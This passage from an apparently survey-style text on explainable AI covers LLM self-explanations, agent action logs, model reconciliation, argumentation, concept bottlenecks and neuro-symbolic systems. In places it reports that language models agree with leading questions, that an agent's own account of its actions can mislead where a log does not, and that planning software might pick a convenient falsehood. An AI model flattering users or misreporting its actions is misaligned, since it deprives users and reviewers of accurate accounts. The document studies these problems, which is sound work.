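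Concealed prejudice was not the main reason explanations misled. When the task was to predict people's incomes, explanations were more likely to mislead if the two cases differed in education or occupation, but not if they differed in sex or race. Some of the misleading results may also be due to chance, because language models can answer the same question differently each time, and Mayne and colleagues recorded only one answer per question. The predictors were AI models too, so the study doesn't show whether people would learn as much from the explanations.

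The evidence on whether larger models explain themselves more faithfully is mixed. Mayne and colleagues found steady improvement with size in one family of open models but no clear trend among commercial ones. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) used a different test. A model proposes a change to the input that would reverse its own answer, and the researchers check whether the answer does reverse. The success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

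A user could run this second test without training. If a bank's language model generates the explanation that it would have approved our applicant with a debt of £8,000, the loan officer can enter that figure and check whether it does. The officer should repeat the test a few times because, as Herrewijnen and colleagues warn, even removing a comma can change a model's answer.

### Leading questions and persuasive answers

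Our applicant might ask, "Was it because of my debt?" A human adviser who wanted to please her could easily say yes, and language models also tend to agree with their users. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that this is one reason self-explanations seem so plausible, since people readily accept reasons that match what they already believe. If the applicant asks about her debt and a suspicious friend asks about her postcode, each might get an answer that confirms their own theory.

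TalkToModel is less exposed to this, because it would translate her question into a request for the importance of debt and compute the answer. A computed answer can still mislead by what it leaves out. If she asks only about debt, she won't learn whether her postcode mattered more. A bank could reduce this problem by always showing the main reasons before it takes questions.

Fluent explanations can also persuade people to accept wrong answers, as some of the experiments on reliance found. Herrewijnen and colleagues therefore recommend that people treat a self-explanation as an argument to examine, not as a report of how the model reached its answer. A medical system, for example, might behave like Miller's Prudence and leave the diagnosis to the doctor. Herrewijnen and colleagues still hold that acting on an unfaithful explanation is unsafe.

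### What an agent did, and why

When a model acts on a user's behalf, the user also needs to know what it has done. Dix, Turchi and Wilson (2025), in *Towards Explainable User Interfaces*, point out that people already lose track of ordinary software, especially on small touchscreens, where a slip of the finger can produce a very different result. If an agent changes things on the screen by itself, even experienced users may wonder what just happened or how to make it happen again.

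An agent's user could see two kinds of account. One is a software log of each page the agent opens, each message it sends and each form it submits. The other is the agent's own description of what it did and why. The log is the better source for what happened because it doesn't depend on the model's ability to describe itself, but it contains no reasons. The description may give reasons, but these can mislead in the same ways as other self-explanations. Showing users the working notes that a model writes before it answers doesn't remove the problem. Mayne and colleagues gave predictors these notes instead of the finished explanations, and again found the text informative but imperfect.

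Herrewijnen and colleagues think that agents' self-explanations can help with audits and complaints, but that high-stakes systems acting without supervision also need monitoring and stronger guarantees of reliability. If an agent at the bank gathered our applicant's records and recommended a refusal, it might write a convincing paragraph about her debts, but a reviewer could see from the log that it had opened last year's file.

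## Explaining in symbols that user and system share

TalkToModel can answer a loan officer's question because the bank's data have labels, such as "income" and "debt", that the officer understands and the software can process. Many systems have no such labels. A neural network that steers a robot uses weights to turn camera pixels into motor commands. Someone who asks why the robot turned left needs an answer in terms other than pixels, weights and motor commands.

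### The case for a symbolic interface

Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021), in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, argue that the system has to supply those terms. Their argument has three premises:

1. In many tasks that people designed, such as lending or running a warehouse, people give advice and reasons in explicit terms, such as "never drive over the cable".
2. Weights, pixels and recordings of movements are not such terms. To use them, people would have to learn the machine's internal code or exchange pictures and videos with it, which takes far too much mental effort in a complicated task.
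3. The machine should do the translating, because the interaction is for people's benefit.

They conclude that such a system needs a symbolic interface, a layer that translates between its internal workings and concepts people already have. Categories that a network forms for efficiency don't count, because they may not match anyone's concepts. The system can work internally with or without symbols, and people can also exchange pictures and demonstrations with it.

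Only the second premise needs evidence. A picture is often enough to show where something is, as when a radiologist points at a shadow on a scan. It is less useful for explaining a rule or a series of actions, the cases Kambhampati and colleagues have in mind.

Miller suggests another reason for using symbols. To get a listener to understand something, an explainer has to break that goal into smaller ones and keep track of which have been reached. Miller conjectures that symbolic systems suit this goal-directed dialogue, and that this is partly why early programs held conversations about their explanations while most newer methods don't. Cawsey's EDGE, an early program, split each explanation into sub-goals and updated a record of what the user knew whenever the user asked for clarification. Miller doesn't test the conjecture, and Cawsey evaluated EDGE only informally. TalkToModel is consistent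 with the conjecture because it uses a small formal language for its conversation, although the model it explains may be a black box.

### Putting an opaque system's reasons into words

Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Gap*, built an interface of this kind for video games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the software plans to jump over a skull to reach a key, and a user asks why the character doesn't just walk left. The software finds an answer as follows:

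1. People supply concepts such as "on a ladder" or "skull on the left", with examples. The software trains a classifier to detect each one in the game.
2. The software tries the user's plan in the game and finds the move that fails.
3. It lists the concepts that were absent when the move failed, counting "no skull on the left" as a concept too. Then it samples similar situations in which the same move works, and crosses out any concept that is absent from one of them.
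4. A concept that remains is probably a condition for the move. The software reports that walking left failed because it requires that there be no skull on the left.

If the software crosses out every concept, people have not given it the right word, and it can say so.

To compare this with saliency maps, the researchers gave students a puzzle in which the player has to turn on a switch before pushing a box. After an illegal move, 23 students read which condition was missing, and 25 saw a saliency map. The first group solved the puzzle in 44 seconds on average and the second in 134. The maps highlighted the switch but could not show that it had to be on, so the second group got less information as well as a different format. The result still supports Kambhampati and colleagues, who argue partly that conditions are hard to convey in pictures.

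### Model reconciliation

A user and a system can share a vocabulary and still disagree about the facts. A robot's planning software has a model of its task, consisting of the starting situation, the goal and the available actions. Each action has conditions, effects and a cost, and the software searches for the plan with the lowest total cost. If the user's mental model of the task differs from the robot's model, the robot's best plan may look foolish to the user.

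Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, define an explanation as a set of corrections to the user's model that makes the robot's plan the best one in it. If π is the robot's plan and M is the user's model, the software looks for the smallest set of corrections E such that

cost of π in (M + E) = lowest cost of any plan in (M + E)

Every correction must agree with the robot's own model.

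Suppose a robot has to take supplies across a damaged hospital, and there are three routes:

| Route | Time | User's model | Robot's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main corridor | 10 minutes | Open | Blocked |
| Loading bay | 15 minutes | Open | Open |
| Basement | 25 minutes | Open | Blocked |

The robot goes through the loading bay, and the user wonders why it is wasting five minutes. The user's model and the robot's differ on two facts, so there are four possible explanations. If the robot says nothing, or mentions only the basement, the user still thinks the corridor is best. If it mentions only the corridor, the user compares 15 minutes through the loading bay with 25 through the basement and agrees with the robot's choice. Mentioning both facts would also work but takes longer, so the robot says only that the main corridor is blocked. If the basement route took 12 minutes instead of 25,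 the robot would have to mention both.

With ten differences there are 1,024 possible sets of corrections, and the software may have to make a new plan for each set it tries. In one family of test problems about stacking blocks, the search took 2 to 19 seconds with three differences and 48 seconds to almost two hours with ten. The explanations were short, and in two of the three families of problems, one to three corrections out of ten were enough.

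The shortest explanation can stop working when the user learns more. The Fetch, a mobile robot with an arm, has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves, and tucking the arm also lowers its body. For a user who knows none of this and wonders why the robot tucks its arm, the shortest explanation is that moving requires a tucked arm. But if the user later learns that moving also requires crouching, they will expect a separate crouch, and the plan will look wrong again. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore also define a longer explanation that still works after any further corrections to the user's understanding of the robot. In this example, the longer explanation is that moving requires crouching and that tucking the arm makes the robot crouch.

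An explanation can also justify the plan but leave the user with a dangerous misconception. The hospital robot never mentions that the basement is blocked, an omission that does no harm unless the user decides to walk through it. Chakraborti and colleagues also raise the possibility that, if designers dropped the rule that corrections must agree with the robot's model, the software could choose a convenient falsehood.

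The method rests on the strong assumptions that the robot knows the user's model and that the user is as good as the software at finding the best plan. Several sets of corrections may tie for smallest, and according to *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), users don't value them equally even when they are equivalent in theory. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) questions whether the plan has to be the best one, because no algorithm can always find the best plan for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete steps. Miller adds that the method compares two models rather than comparing the plan with the alternative the user has in mind, so the explanation may not answer the user's question.

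### Tests with people

The same team, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), tested the idea in a mock rescue in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. They first asked people to play the robot and justify a route to a teammate with an outdated map. Twelve people could mark as many corrections on the map as they liked, and they mostly marked every difference. Ten others had to use as little information as possible, and they mostly gave the minimal explanations that the software would have generated. So people don't naturally keep explanations minimal, at least when the full list is short. Many of the first group also added notes, and some participants compared the route with particular alternatives, much as Miller would expect.

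Another 27 people judged whether the robot's routes were the best available or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a right answer and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for requesting an explanation. Most of those who asked for an explanation answered correctly. The researchers counted only people who had asked, so the result doesn't show how many would have been right without an explanation. About a third of the time, people asked for an explanation even when the route was the best on their own map. Evidently they could not always tell that it was the best, although the theory assumes that they can.

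### Explanation as argument

In model reconciliation, the robot corrects the user, but sometimes the user is right. Our loan applicant, for example, may have repaid most of the £20,000 that the bank thinks she owes. Argumentation-based explanation lets the user and the system make claims and attack each other's claims.

In the simplest version, the software stores a list of arguments and a record of which ones attack which. It accepts every argument that nothing attacks and rejects whatever those arguments attack. Then it accepts any argument whose attackers have all been rejected, and repeats these steps until nothing changes. The table shows what happens at the bank as each side adds arguments.

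| Argument | Added by | Attacks | Does the software accept argument 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lend, because she has had the same job for ten years | Bank | – | Yes |
| 2. Her debt of £20,000 is too high | Bank | 1 | No |
| 3. She has repaid most of it | Applicant | 2 | Yes |
| 4. The credit record shows no repayment | Bank | 3 | No |
| 5. The credit record is a year old | Applicant | 4 | Yes |

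Nothing attacks argument 5, the last in the chain, so the software accepts it and rejects 4. Argument 3 then has no remaining attacker, so the software accepts 3, rejects 2 and accepts 1. If two arguments attack only each other, the software accepts neither. The applicant can follow the chain to see why the bank would refuse her and which argument she has to attack.

Most reasons are stronger or weaker instead of simply right or wrong, so many systems use numbers. Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026), in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, give each argument an initial strength v between 0 and 1, then adjust it for the arguments that support or attack it. Several supporters or attackers have a combined force of 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)… and so on. If s is the force of the supporters and a is the force of the attackers, then

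strength = v + (1 − v)(s − a) if s is at least a

strength = v − v(a − s) if a is greater

Suppose "lend" starts at 0.5, her steady job supports it with 0.6, and her debt attacks it with 0.8. The attack exceeds the support by 0.2, so the strength of "lend" falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4, and a bank that requires 0.5 refuses her. She then attacks the debt argument with proof of repayment, at strength 0.9. The debt argument drops to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.08, and "lend" rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.76. *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* (Kampik, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives counterfactual explanations for arguments by starting from a desired ranking and looking for changes to the initial strengths that would produce it.

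Dejl and colleagues use a language model to draft the arguments and their initial strengths from written guidelines. They applied this method to choosing treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, and it performed competitively with a language model that reasons before answering. A doctor who disagrees can change a strength or add an argument. The change then applies to every later patient who meets the argument's conditions, so a wrong correction would affect all of them too. In one case study, correcting a single case substantially improved the system's performance.

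They call these explanations faithful by construction because the arguments and the formula produce the recommendation. This is true of the calculation, but a language model assigned the initial strengths, and the calculation doesn't explain why one argument got 0.8 instead of 0.5. That difference can be enough to change the result.

Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, propose argumentation as a basis for Miller's evaluative AI, which shows people the evidence for and against each option. In their scheme, evidence can bear on other evidence, as the proof of repayment bears on the debt. They want small changes in the numbers to leave the ranking of the options mostly intact, but say it is unclear whether existing formulas ensure this.

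Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024) add in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* that a system people can contest must revise its decision process when a challenge succeeds. Argumentation software can do this, but someone still has to make the bank accept the applicant's arguments.

*Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) combined argumentation with model reconciliation. In their dialogues, the user can ask for a reason, attack it or acknowledge it, and the system replies with support or a counterargument. The system therefore doesn't have to know the user's model in advance. The system doesn't change the decision, and the aim is for the user to understand it, whether or not they agree.

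They tested this on 97 people who had to find out why an imaginary household robot had no internet connection. One group received a single explanation, and the other could choose from a set of follow-up challenges. On four multiple-choice questions, the first group averaged 0.30 correct answers and the second 2.60. Guessing would average 1.0, so the single explanation probably left out most of the answers and may have pointed people to wrong ones. The study shows that people learn more when they can get more information. To test whether argument itself helps, they would have had to give the first group the same facts in a plain list.

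### Machine coaching

A person can also use arguments to teach a system. In machine coaching, which Michael is developing at the Open University of Cyprus, the system makes a decision and the coach asks why, even if the decision is right. The system gives an argument made of a few concepts, and the coach can ask it to break these down. If the coach finds the argument unacceptable, they offer a counterargument. The system stores the counterargument and gives it priority over any existing argument that conflicts with it.

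For instance, the bank's system might refuse a self-employed applicant because her income is irregular. A loan officer could reply that irregular income doesn't matter if the yearly total has been steady for three years. The officer only has to find a reply that works for this case, not write a complete lending policy.

Michael reports a proof that, with high probability, this process efficiently produces a system that makes the right decision for the right reasons in a large share of future cases. "Right" means what the coach would accept, so a prejudiced officer would produce a prejudiced system, although an auditor could read its arguments. Michael bases the claim that coaching takes little effort on general research into human reasoning and reports no test with coaches.

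### When a symbol means something else

The most serious objection to all these methods is that the system's symbols may not mean what the user thinks they mean. Researchers use the term "grounding" for connecting a symbol to the things it stands for. Suppose our bank's system refuses someone and lists lack of a "stable income" as the reason. She takes this to mean that her earnings vary, but the software applies the label to anyone who has had the same employer for two years. She could be a freelancer who earns the same amount every month, in which case she will misunderstand the explanation even though it is readable and faithful to the calculation.

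*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a wheelchair-mounted robot arm built for people with severe motor impairments. When a user asks why the robot can't do something, a language model searches the robot's symbolic records for the reason. The records listed a kitchen cabinet under its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes took for an IKEA bag. After the researchers added a dictionary of unusual terms, the share of correct explanations for unavailable actions rose from 78.8% to 92.4%.

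Kambhampati and colleagues accept that grounding will always be imperfect. They recommend training the system on the user's own examples of each concept, keeping track of its uncertainty, and asking the user when a meaning is in doubt. Sreedharan and colleagues' game software does some of this by treating each classifier's output as evidence that may be wrong. Michael's coach can ask what "stable income" consists of and correct the answer.

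These replies work best when the user uses the system often. A loan applicant who sees one letter can't help shape the bank's vocabulary, so the bank would have to print its definition of "stable income" beside the term. Even a well-grounded vocabulary can mislead if it is too small. If the bank's explainer has words for income and debt but none for postcode, it may attribute a refusal to debt when postcode had more influence. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that explanations built from the user's own concepts can easily confirm what the user already believes. Their software can report that it has found no adequate explanation, but it may not detect a wrong explanation that happens to fit.

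### Skills without words

Some skills, such as a radiologist's ability to spot tumours, are hard to put into words, and a list of symbols won't capture them. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that people invent words even for largely physical skills, such as the "pick and roll" in basketball. They want to use symbols alongside pictures and demonstrations. In one of their projects, for example, a person demonstrates a task to a robot, and the software uses a list of named goals to work out which parts of the demonstration matter.

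The basketball example supports the argument less than it seems to, because "pick and roll" tells a trained player which move to make but doesn't teach anyone how to make it. The argument for a symbolic interface is therefore strong for rules, facts and plans, but much weaker for perception and movement. It may also be weak when a system is better than any person, because people may have no word for what the system has detected. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that such a system could teach people new concepts, as tutoring software does.

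### Do language models make formal symbols unnecessary?

Kambhampati and colleagues wrote before language models could hold a fluent conversation about almost anything. Users can now ask questions and get answers in ordinary words, without anyone drawing up a list of concepts. This serves much of the symbolic interface's purpose, so collecting vocabulary now looks partly out of date.

But words are useful in an explanation only if they connect to what the system did. Besch and colleagues tested this by giving the same language model a camera image and the user's question without the robot's records. It did considerably worse on every test. A stronger model would probably interpret the picture better, but it would still lack the information in the records. If the robot refuses to put a cup in an open microwave because its records wrongly list the microwave as closed, the picture shows the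 open microwave but not the error that caused the refusal.

The language model has access to the robot's records, so it can tell the user that the robot has recorded the microwave as closed. If the user replies that it is open, the software changes the entry. Besch and colleagues tested this on 40 recorded situations and in their own demonstrations, but the robot's intended users have not yet tried it. The software accepts the user's correction without checking it, which is a risk if the user is mistaken.

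When a language model makes the decision itself, there may be no such records, and its account of its reasons is only partly reliable. Dejl and colleagues instead have the model write down arguments first, then use a formula to make the decision. The bank could do the same, which would give our applicant a list of arguments to challenge instead of a fluent paragraph.

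## Hybrid models built from networks, concepts and rules

Dejl and colleagues' system for choosing brain-tumour treatments is a hybrid because a language model drafts the arguments and a fixed formula turns them into a recommendation. Hybrid, or neuro-symbolic, systems combine a neural network with symbolic components such as rules or logical formulas. The network is meant to process photographs, scans and free text, which rules handle badly, and the symbolic components are meant to give people something they can read and correct.

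*Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026) reviews 273 studies from January 2017 to June 2025 that used symbols to explain or constrain neural networks. It sorts the studies by the stage at which the symbols are introduced.

| Approach | When the symbols come in | Studies | Of these, 2020–2022 | Of these, 2023–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting rules | After training | 79 | 37 | 35 |
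| Injecting knowledge | During training | 71 | 18 | 42 |
| Building symbols in | Whenever the model runs | 123 | 46 | 69 |

Work on extraction has levelled off, while the other two approaches have grown. The counts are rough because the search covered only leading journals and conferences and could have missed relevant papers that don't use words like "symbolic".

Stan and colleagues also found few tests with people, as in the rest of the field. They cite a 3,800-participant experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others in which people who could see how a model worked were worse at catching its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

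### Extracting rules from a trained network

Extraction leaves the network unchanged. The software runs many applications through the network, records the decisions, and searches for a set of if-then rules or a decision tree that reproduces them. The result is a surrogate, like LIME's linear model, but it often covers all applicants instead of only cases similar to one applicant's. Its fidelity is the share of cases in which the rules and the network give the same answer.

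Suppose our bank extracts rules from its network and checks them on 1,000 applications. With invented figures, the results might look like this:

| Extracted rules | Decisions that match the network's |
|---|---|
| One rule: refuse if debt is over £15,000 | 820 |
| Five rules | 930 |
| Sixty rules | 985 |

Short rule sets miss unusual cases, and sets long enough to catch them become unreadable, a trade-off that Stan and colleagues describe as typical. A loan officer could memorise one rule and check an application against five, but would be unlikely to read sixty. For tabular data, a pruned list often achieves high fidelity at a manageable length. For images, the rules either become too numerous or cover only a small part of what the network does.

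An average can also hide the fact that most mismatches fall in one group. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 applicants are self-employed, and the five rules match the network for 890 of the 900 others but only 40 of the 100 self-employed. Fidelity is still 93%, but for 60 of the self-employed applicants, the rules explain a different decision from the one the network made. Stan and colleagues recommend checking fidelity separately for each group and extracting the rules again on a schedule, in case they no longer match the network.

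Even rules that match every decision may not give the network's reasons, since two models can refuse the same people on different grounds.

### Turning a rule into a training penalty

Injection starts from a rule that people already have and trains the network to respect it. The usual objective has the same form as the one that lets users mark irrelevant inputs, and λ again sets how much the extra term counts:

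loss = prediction error + λ × violation of the rule

Training adjusts the network in small steps, so the violation has to be a number that can shrink gradually. Suppose the bank must refuse anyone who is bankrupt. Its network takes an applicant's documents and outputs a probability of 0.9 that she is bankrupt, but only 0.3 that the bank should refuse her. The bank breaks its rule if she is bankrupt and it doesn't refuse her. If we treat bankruptcy and refusal as independent, the violation is 0.9 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.63. Raising the probability of refusal to 0.95 would reduce the violation to 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045.

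A large λ can reduce accuracy if the rule is wrong or incomplete. A penalty also doesn't guarantee that the network will always satisfy the rule, and the network may satisfy it in the wrong way. In the example, lowering the predicted probability of bankruptcy from 0.9 to 0.05 would reduce the violation to 0.035, even though the applicant is still bankrupt. Stan and colleagues list this kind of problem among the common failures. If a rule has no exceptions, the bank should use a hard constraint, such as software that refuses every application with a recorded bankruptcy, whatever the network's output.

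An injected rule gives people a fact about the model's behaviour but not the reasons for a decision. If the bank builds its model so that a higher debt can never raise the score, our applicant knows that reducing her debt can't lower her score as long as her other figures stay the same. She couldn't learn this from her SHAP value, but she still doesn't know why she scored 0.1.

Some rules also achieve less than they seem to. A bank might prohibit the use of postcodes in its model, but Stan and colleagues point out that a model can reconstruct much of that information from property values or the types of local business.

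### Concept bottlenecks

The best-known way to build symbols into a network is the concept bottleneck model, which Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested on x-rays of arthritic knees. It works in two stages:

1. A network examines the x-ray and estimates ten concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the space in the joint.
2. A smaller network predicts the severity of the arthritis from those ten estimates alone.

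To build one, developers take an ordinary network, resize one layer to have one unit per concept, and penalise any difference between each unit's output and a radiologist's rating of that concept during training. Once trained, the model estimates the concepts itself.

A user can then correct a concept. Suppose, for simplicity, that the second stage calculates severity as 1.5 × narrowing + 1.0 × bone spurs. The first stage estimates narrowing at 0.8 and spurs at 0.9, so the severity is 1.2 + 0.9 = 2.1. The radiologist sees that the apparent spur is a flaw in the image and sets the spur value to 0. The software reruns the second stage and gets 1.2. The correction applies only to this patient and involves no retraining, unlike the corrections in explanatory interactive learning.

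The radiologist can also ask what the model would predict without the narrowing. As with other counterfactuals, the answer describes the model's behavior rather than the knee.

When the team replaced some of the model's estimates with the recorded ratings, its predictions became much more accurate. But this simulated a user who is always right. Real radiologists would sometimes change an estimate that was already correct, and might not know which of the ten estimates to check.

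The team also tried the method on photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. The table compares the errors of bottleneck models with those of standard networks, so lower is better in both columns. The x-ray column shows a typical error in the severity grade.

| Model | X-rays: typical error | Birds: wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
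| Bottleneck, both stages trained together | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Bottleneck, stages trained separately | 0.435 | 24.0% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the x-rays, but it reduced accuracy on the birds by between 2.4 and 6.5 percentage points. It also requires many labels. Ten ratings for each of 36,369 x-rays come to more than 360,000, and 112 attributes for each of 11,788 bird photographs come to about 1.3 million. The bird labels were so noisy that the team took a majority vote for each species, so if most crows in the data were labeled as having black wings, all crows were given that label.

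These datasets already existed, but a hospital with a new problem would have to pay experts to label its scans. Large pretrained models can now supply some labels. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) notes in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that the resulting concept models still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks, and that the approach may not work in specialised fields.

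A concept bottleneck would be of little use to our bank as long as its model uses figures that already have names, but it would be more useful if a network assessed business plans or bank statements.

### Concepts that carry hidden information

A bottleneck is supposed to let only the named concepts through. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) tested this by training models on the knee x-rays with just one concept each. For the first concept, a predictor given the radiologists' actual rating had a typical error of 0.62. A bottleneck model with both stages trained together, which used only its own estimate of that concept, had an error of 0.49. For the tenth concept, the errors were 0.80 and 0.44.

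An estimate of a concept can predict severity better than the concept's true value only if it contains additional information. Researchers call this leakage. It can happen because each unit outputs a number with many decimal places. Values of 0.71 and 0.74 might both mean "probably a bone spur", but the second stage could learn to treat 0.74 as a sign of a worse knee. When Margeloiu and colleagues trained the stages separately, the errors were 0.58 and 0.79, much closer to those of the predictor that was given the true rating.

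Leakage has a definition in terms of mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. If C is a true concept, Ĉ is the model's representation of it and Y is the outcome, there is leakage when

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron, 2025) proposes one score for this and another for when one concept's representation contains extra information about a different concept.

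At the bank, a "stable income" score of 0.7 might also contain some information about the applicant's postcode. People could then no longer read it as a 70% probability that her income is stable, a problem that *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) describes. A loan officer who changed the score to 1 would also overwrite the hidden information, with unpredictable effects on the decision. One remedy, used by some of the models that *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) discusses, is to round every concept to yes or no before the second stage. This leaves much less room for hidden information but also discards real uncertainty about the concept.

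Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is desirable because lists of concepts are rarely complete. For example, a model can't reliably recognise reptiles if its list of concepts leaves out "scales". He tested this on the bird photographs with only 22 of the concepts. A model with little leakage identified 47.6% of the birds correctly, while a model that added 500 unlabelled units to the 22 concepts identified 73.3%. The two models estimated the concepts about equally well.

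Models like this can stop responding properly to corrections, because the second stage can rely on the unlabelled units instead of the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga prevented this by adding a term to the training objective that penalises wrong answers when every concept is set to its true value. This trains the second stage to use the concepts, and correcting them improved its answers. On average, about 4.3 of the five inputs with the largest weights for each species were the same as in the model with little leakage, compared with two without the extra term.

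This is good evidence that a leaky model can be accurate and still respond to corrections, but it doesn't show that the model's explanations are complete. The gain of almost 26 points presumably comes from the unlabelled units, so they must have determined the answer for many photographs. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no concept model can fully explain its predictions if its list of concepts is incomplete. That seems wrong for a model without leakage. Its second stage uses only the concepts, so they fully explain its prediction even if they leave out something important about the bird.

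A birdwatcher would probably prefer the accurate model, even with a partial explanation. Our applicant has more to lose, because the unlabelled units could encode her postcode, which a letter listing the concepts would omit.

### "Never use gray"

Readable concepts let people correct a mistake that is hard to point to in a picture. Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2021), in *Right for the Right Concept*, generated images of simple objects in three classes. Images in the first class contained a large cube and a large cylinder. The large cube was gray in all the training images of that class, but it could be any colour in the test images. The second class had a similar flaw involving the material of a sphere, and the third had none.

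An ordinary network learned the shortcut. A heat map highlighted the cube but did not show whether the network used its shape or its gray colour. Marking the relevant objects in the training images hardly helped, because the same pixels carry both the shape and the colour.

The team's hybrid model turns each image into a table that lists every object's shape, size, material, colour and position. A second network then classifies the image from the table. Because colour has its own columns, the explanation can show that "gray" mattered, and a user can mark it as irrelevant. Training then penalises the model for giving weight to that entry.

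| Model | Accuracy when the shortcut works | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.6% | 70.3% |
| Ordinary network, relevant objects marked | 99.7% | 70.8% |
| Hybrid | 98.6% | 81.7% |
| Hybrid, corrected with the true rule for each class | 100% | 91.3% |

The hybrid also learned the shortcut, but its readable table made the mistake easier to correct. The correction added almost ten points, although the researchers gave the model the true rule for every class, which a user working on a real problem might not know.

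The team also tested a single instruction never to use gray. Accuracy on the first class rose from 53.0% to 83.5%, but accuracy over all three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. Since the classes were the same size, average accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96% to 83%. The results varied a lot between training runs, but they suggest that even a correct instruction for one class can reduce accuracy on others.

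Stammer and colleagues simulated the user's feedback and used a first stage they had already trained to recognise these objects almost perfectly. The second stage is also less symbolic than it sounds, because it is a neural network explained by feature attribution over the table's entries. The user can read the named inputs but not the rule the network applies to them.

### Minimal reasons

When the second stage consists of explicit rules, software can work out exactly which facts forced a decision. Suppose our bank refuses an application if the debt is high, or if the income is low and the credit history is short. Our applicant has high debt, a low income and a short credit history.

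A minimal reason, or abductive explanation, is a set of facts about her that guarantees the refusal whatever her other facts are, and that stops guaranteeing it if any one fact is removed. Paul, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI*, write the guarantee as follows, where v is her application, c is the decision and κ is the system:

for every possible application x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in the set, then κ(x) = c

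She has two minimal reasons. One is her high debt, which is enough by itself. The other is her low income and short history, which are enough only together.

| What she changes | Decision |
|---|---|
| Debt only | Refused, because of income and history |
| Income only, history only, or both | Refused, because of debt |
| Debt and income | Approved |
| Debt and history | Approved |

If the bank's letter gave high debt as the reason, the explanation would be true and logically sound, but the applicant could spend a year paying off the debt and still be refused for another reason. To get the loan, she has to change at least one fact in every minimal reason for the refusal, so the bank should give her all of those reasons or list the smallest combinations of changes that would work.

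The software finds a minimal reason by looking for contradictions. It starts with the bank's rule, her three facts and the false assumption that the bank approved her, which can't all be true. Then it removes one fact at a time:

1. It removes the high debt. Low income and short history still contradict an approval, so the debt can stay out.
2. It removes the low income. A short history alone is compatible with an approval, so the income has to go back in.
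3. It removes the short history. A low income alone is also compatible with an approval, so the history goes back in too.

This leaves income and history. If the software had removed income first, it would have been left with debt. So if a bank reported only the first explanation it found, the order of the columns in its database would determine which true explanation it gave.

Paul and colleagues extend the method to systems in which a network reads the input and rules draw conclusions from what it reads. In one example, a network reads two handwritten binary numbers, 000 and 101, and the system applies a rule to determine that the first is not greater than the second. The first digit of each number is enough to guarantee this result. The software then looks for a minimal set of pixels that guarantees how the network reads each of those two digits. It can ignore the other four digits, which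 saves a lot of computing.

Unlike LIME, this method gives a guarantee instead of an approximation. But checking a network against every possible image can take far too long, so the software can restrict the guarantee to images close to the original. A set of pixels is also much less informative than a rule, because it shows which marks were sufficient for the network to read a 1 but not why they were sufficient.

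### Readable rules on top of an opaque network

Paul and colleagues accept that the network in such a system remains a black box. Suppose our bank's network reads a scanned payslip and records £30,000 instead of £80,000. The system then applies its rules and refuses the applicant for low income, even though every step she can read is correct. Mistakes also accumulate. If the network reads each of five facts correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all five right only 77% of the time.

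Many hybrid systems have no readable layer between the network and the rules. In *Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Zhang and Sheng (2024) sorted 191 studies into five levels of explainability, based on how readable the intermediate layer and the decision process were. They put 74 in the lowest level, where the layer usually consists of long lists of numbers that readers can't interpret. Another 110 were in the next level, where both the layer and the decision process are only partly readable, and the remaining seven were in the top three levels. The sorting depends on the researchers' judgement, but the result is so lopsided that a few disagreements wouldn't change it. Zhang and Sheng conclude that the gain in explainability is "less evident than imagined".

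When several components do have explanations, these still need to be combined. Nolle, Stahl and El-Mihoub (2023), in *On Explanations for Hybrid Artificial Intelligence*, propose that each component write its explanation to a shared database, from which other software assembles a single account. They leave open how to assemble it when one component repeatedly calls another.

For the payslip, a simpler remedy is to show the applicant the scan alongside the figure the network read from it. That would not help with a judgement such as "unconvincing business plan", where the network's reasons are in dispute.

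### Learned parts as tools

In *Explaining Explaining*, Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues (2024) favour hybrids in which symbolic reasoning controls the system. They argue that explainable AI mostly justifies black boxes after the fact, and that human-centred research identifies what users need but can't provide it while it remains committed to machine learning. Their agents reason with a hand-built store of concepts and plans, and use learned components only as tools for tasks that nobody needs explained or where mistakes do little harm, such as moving a robot's arm.

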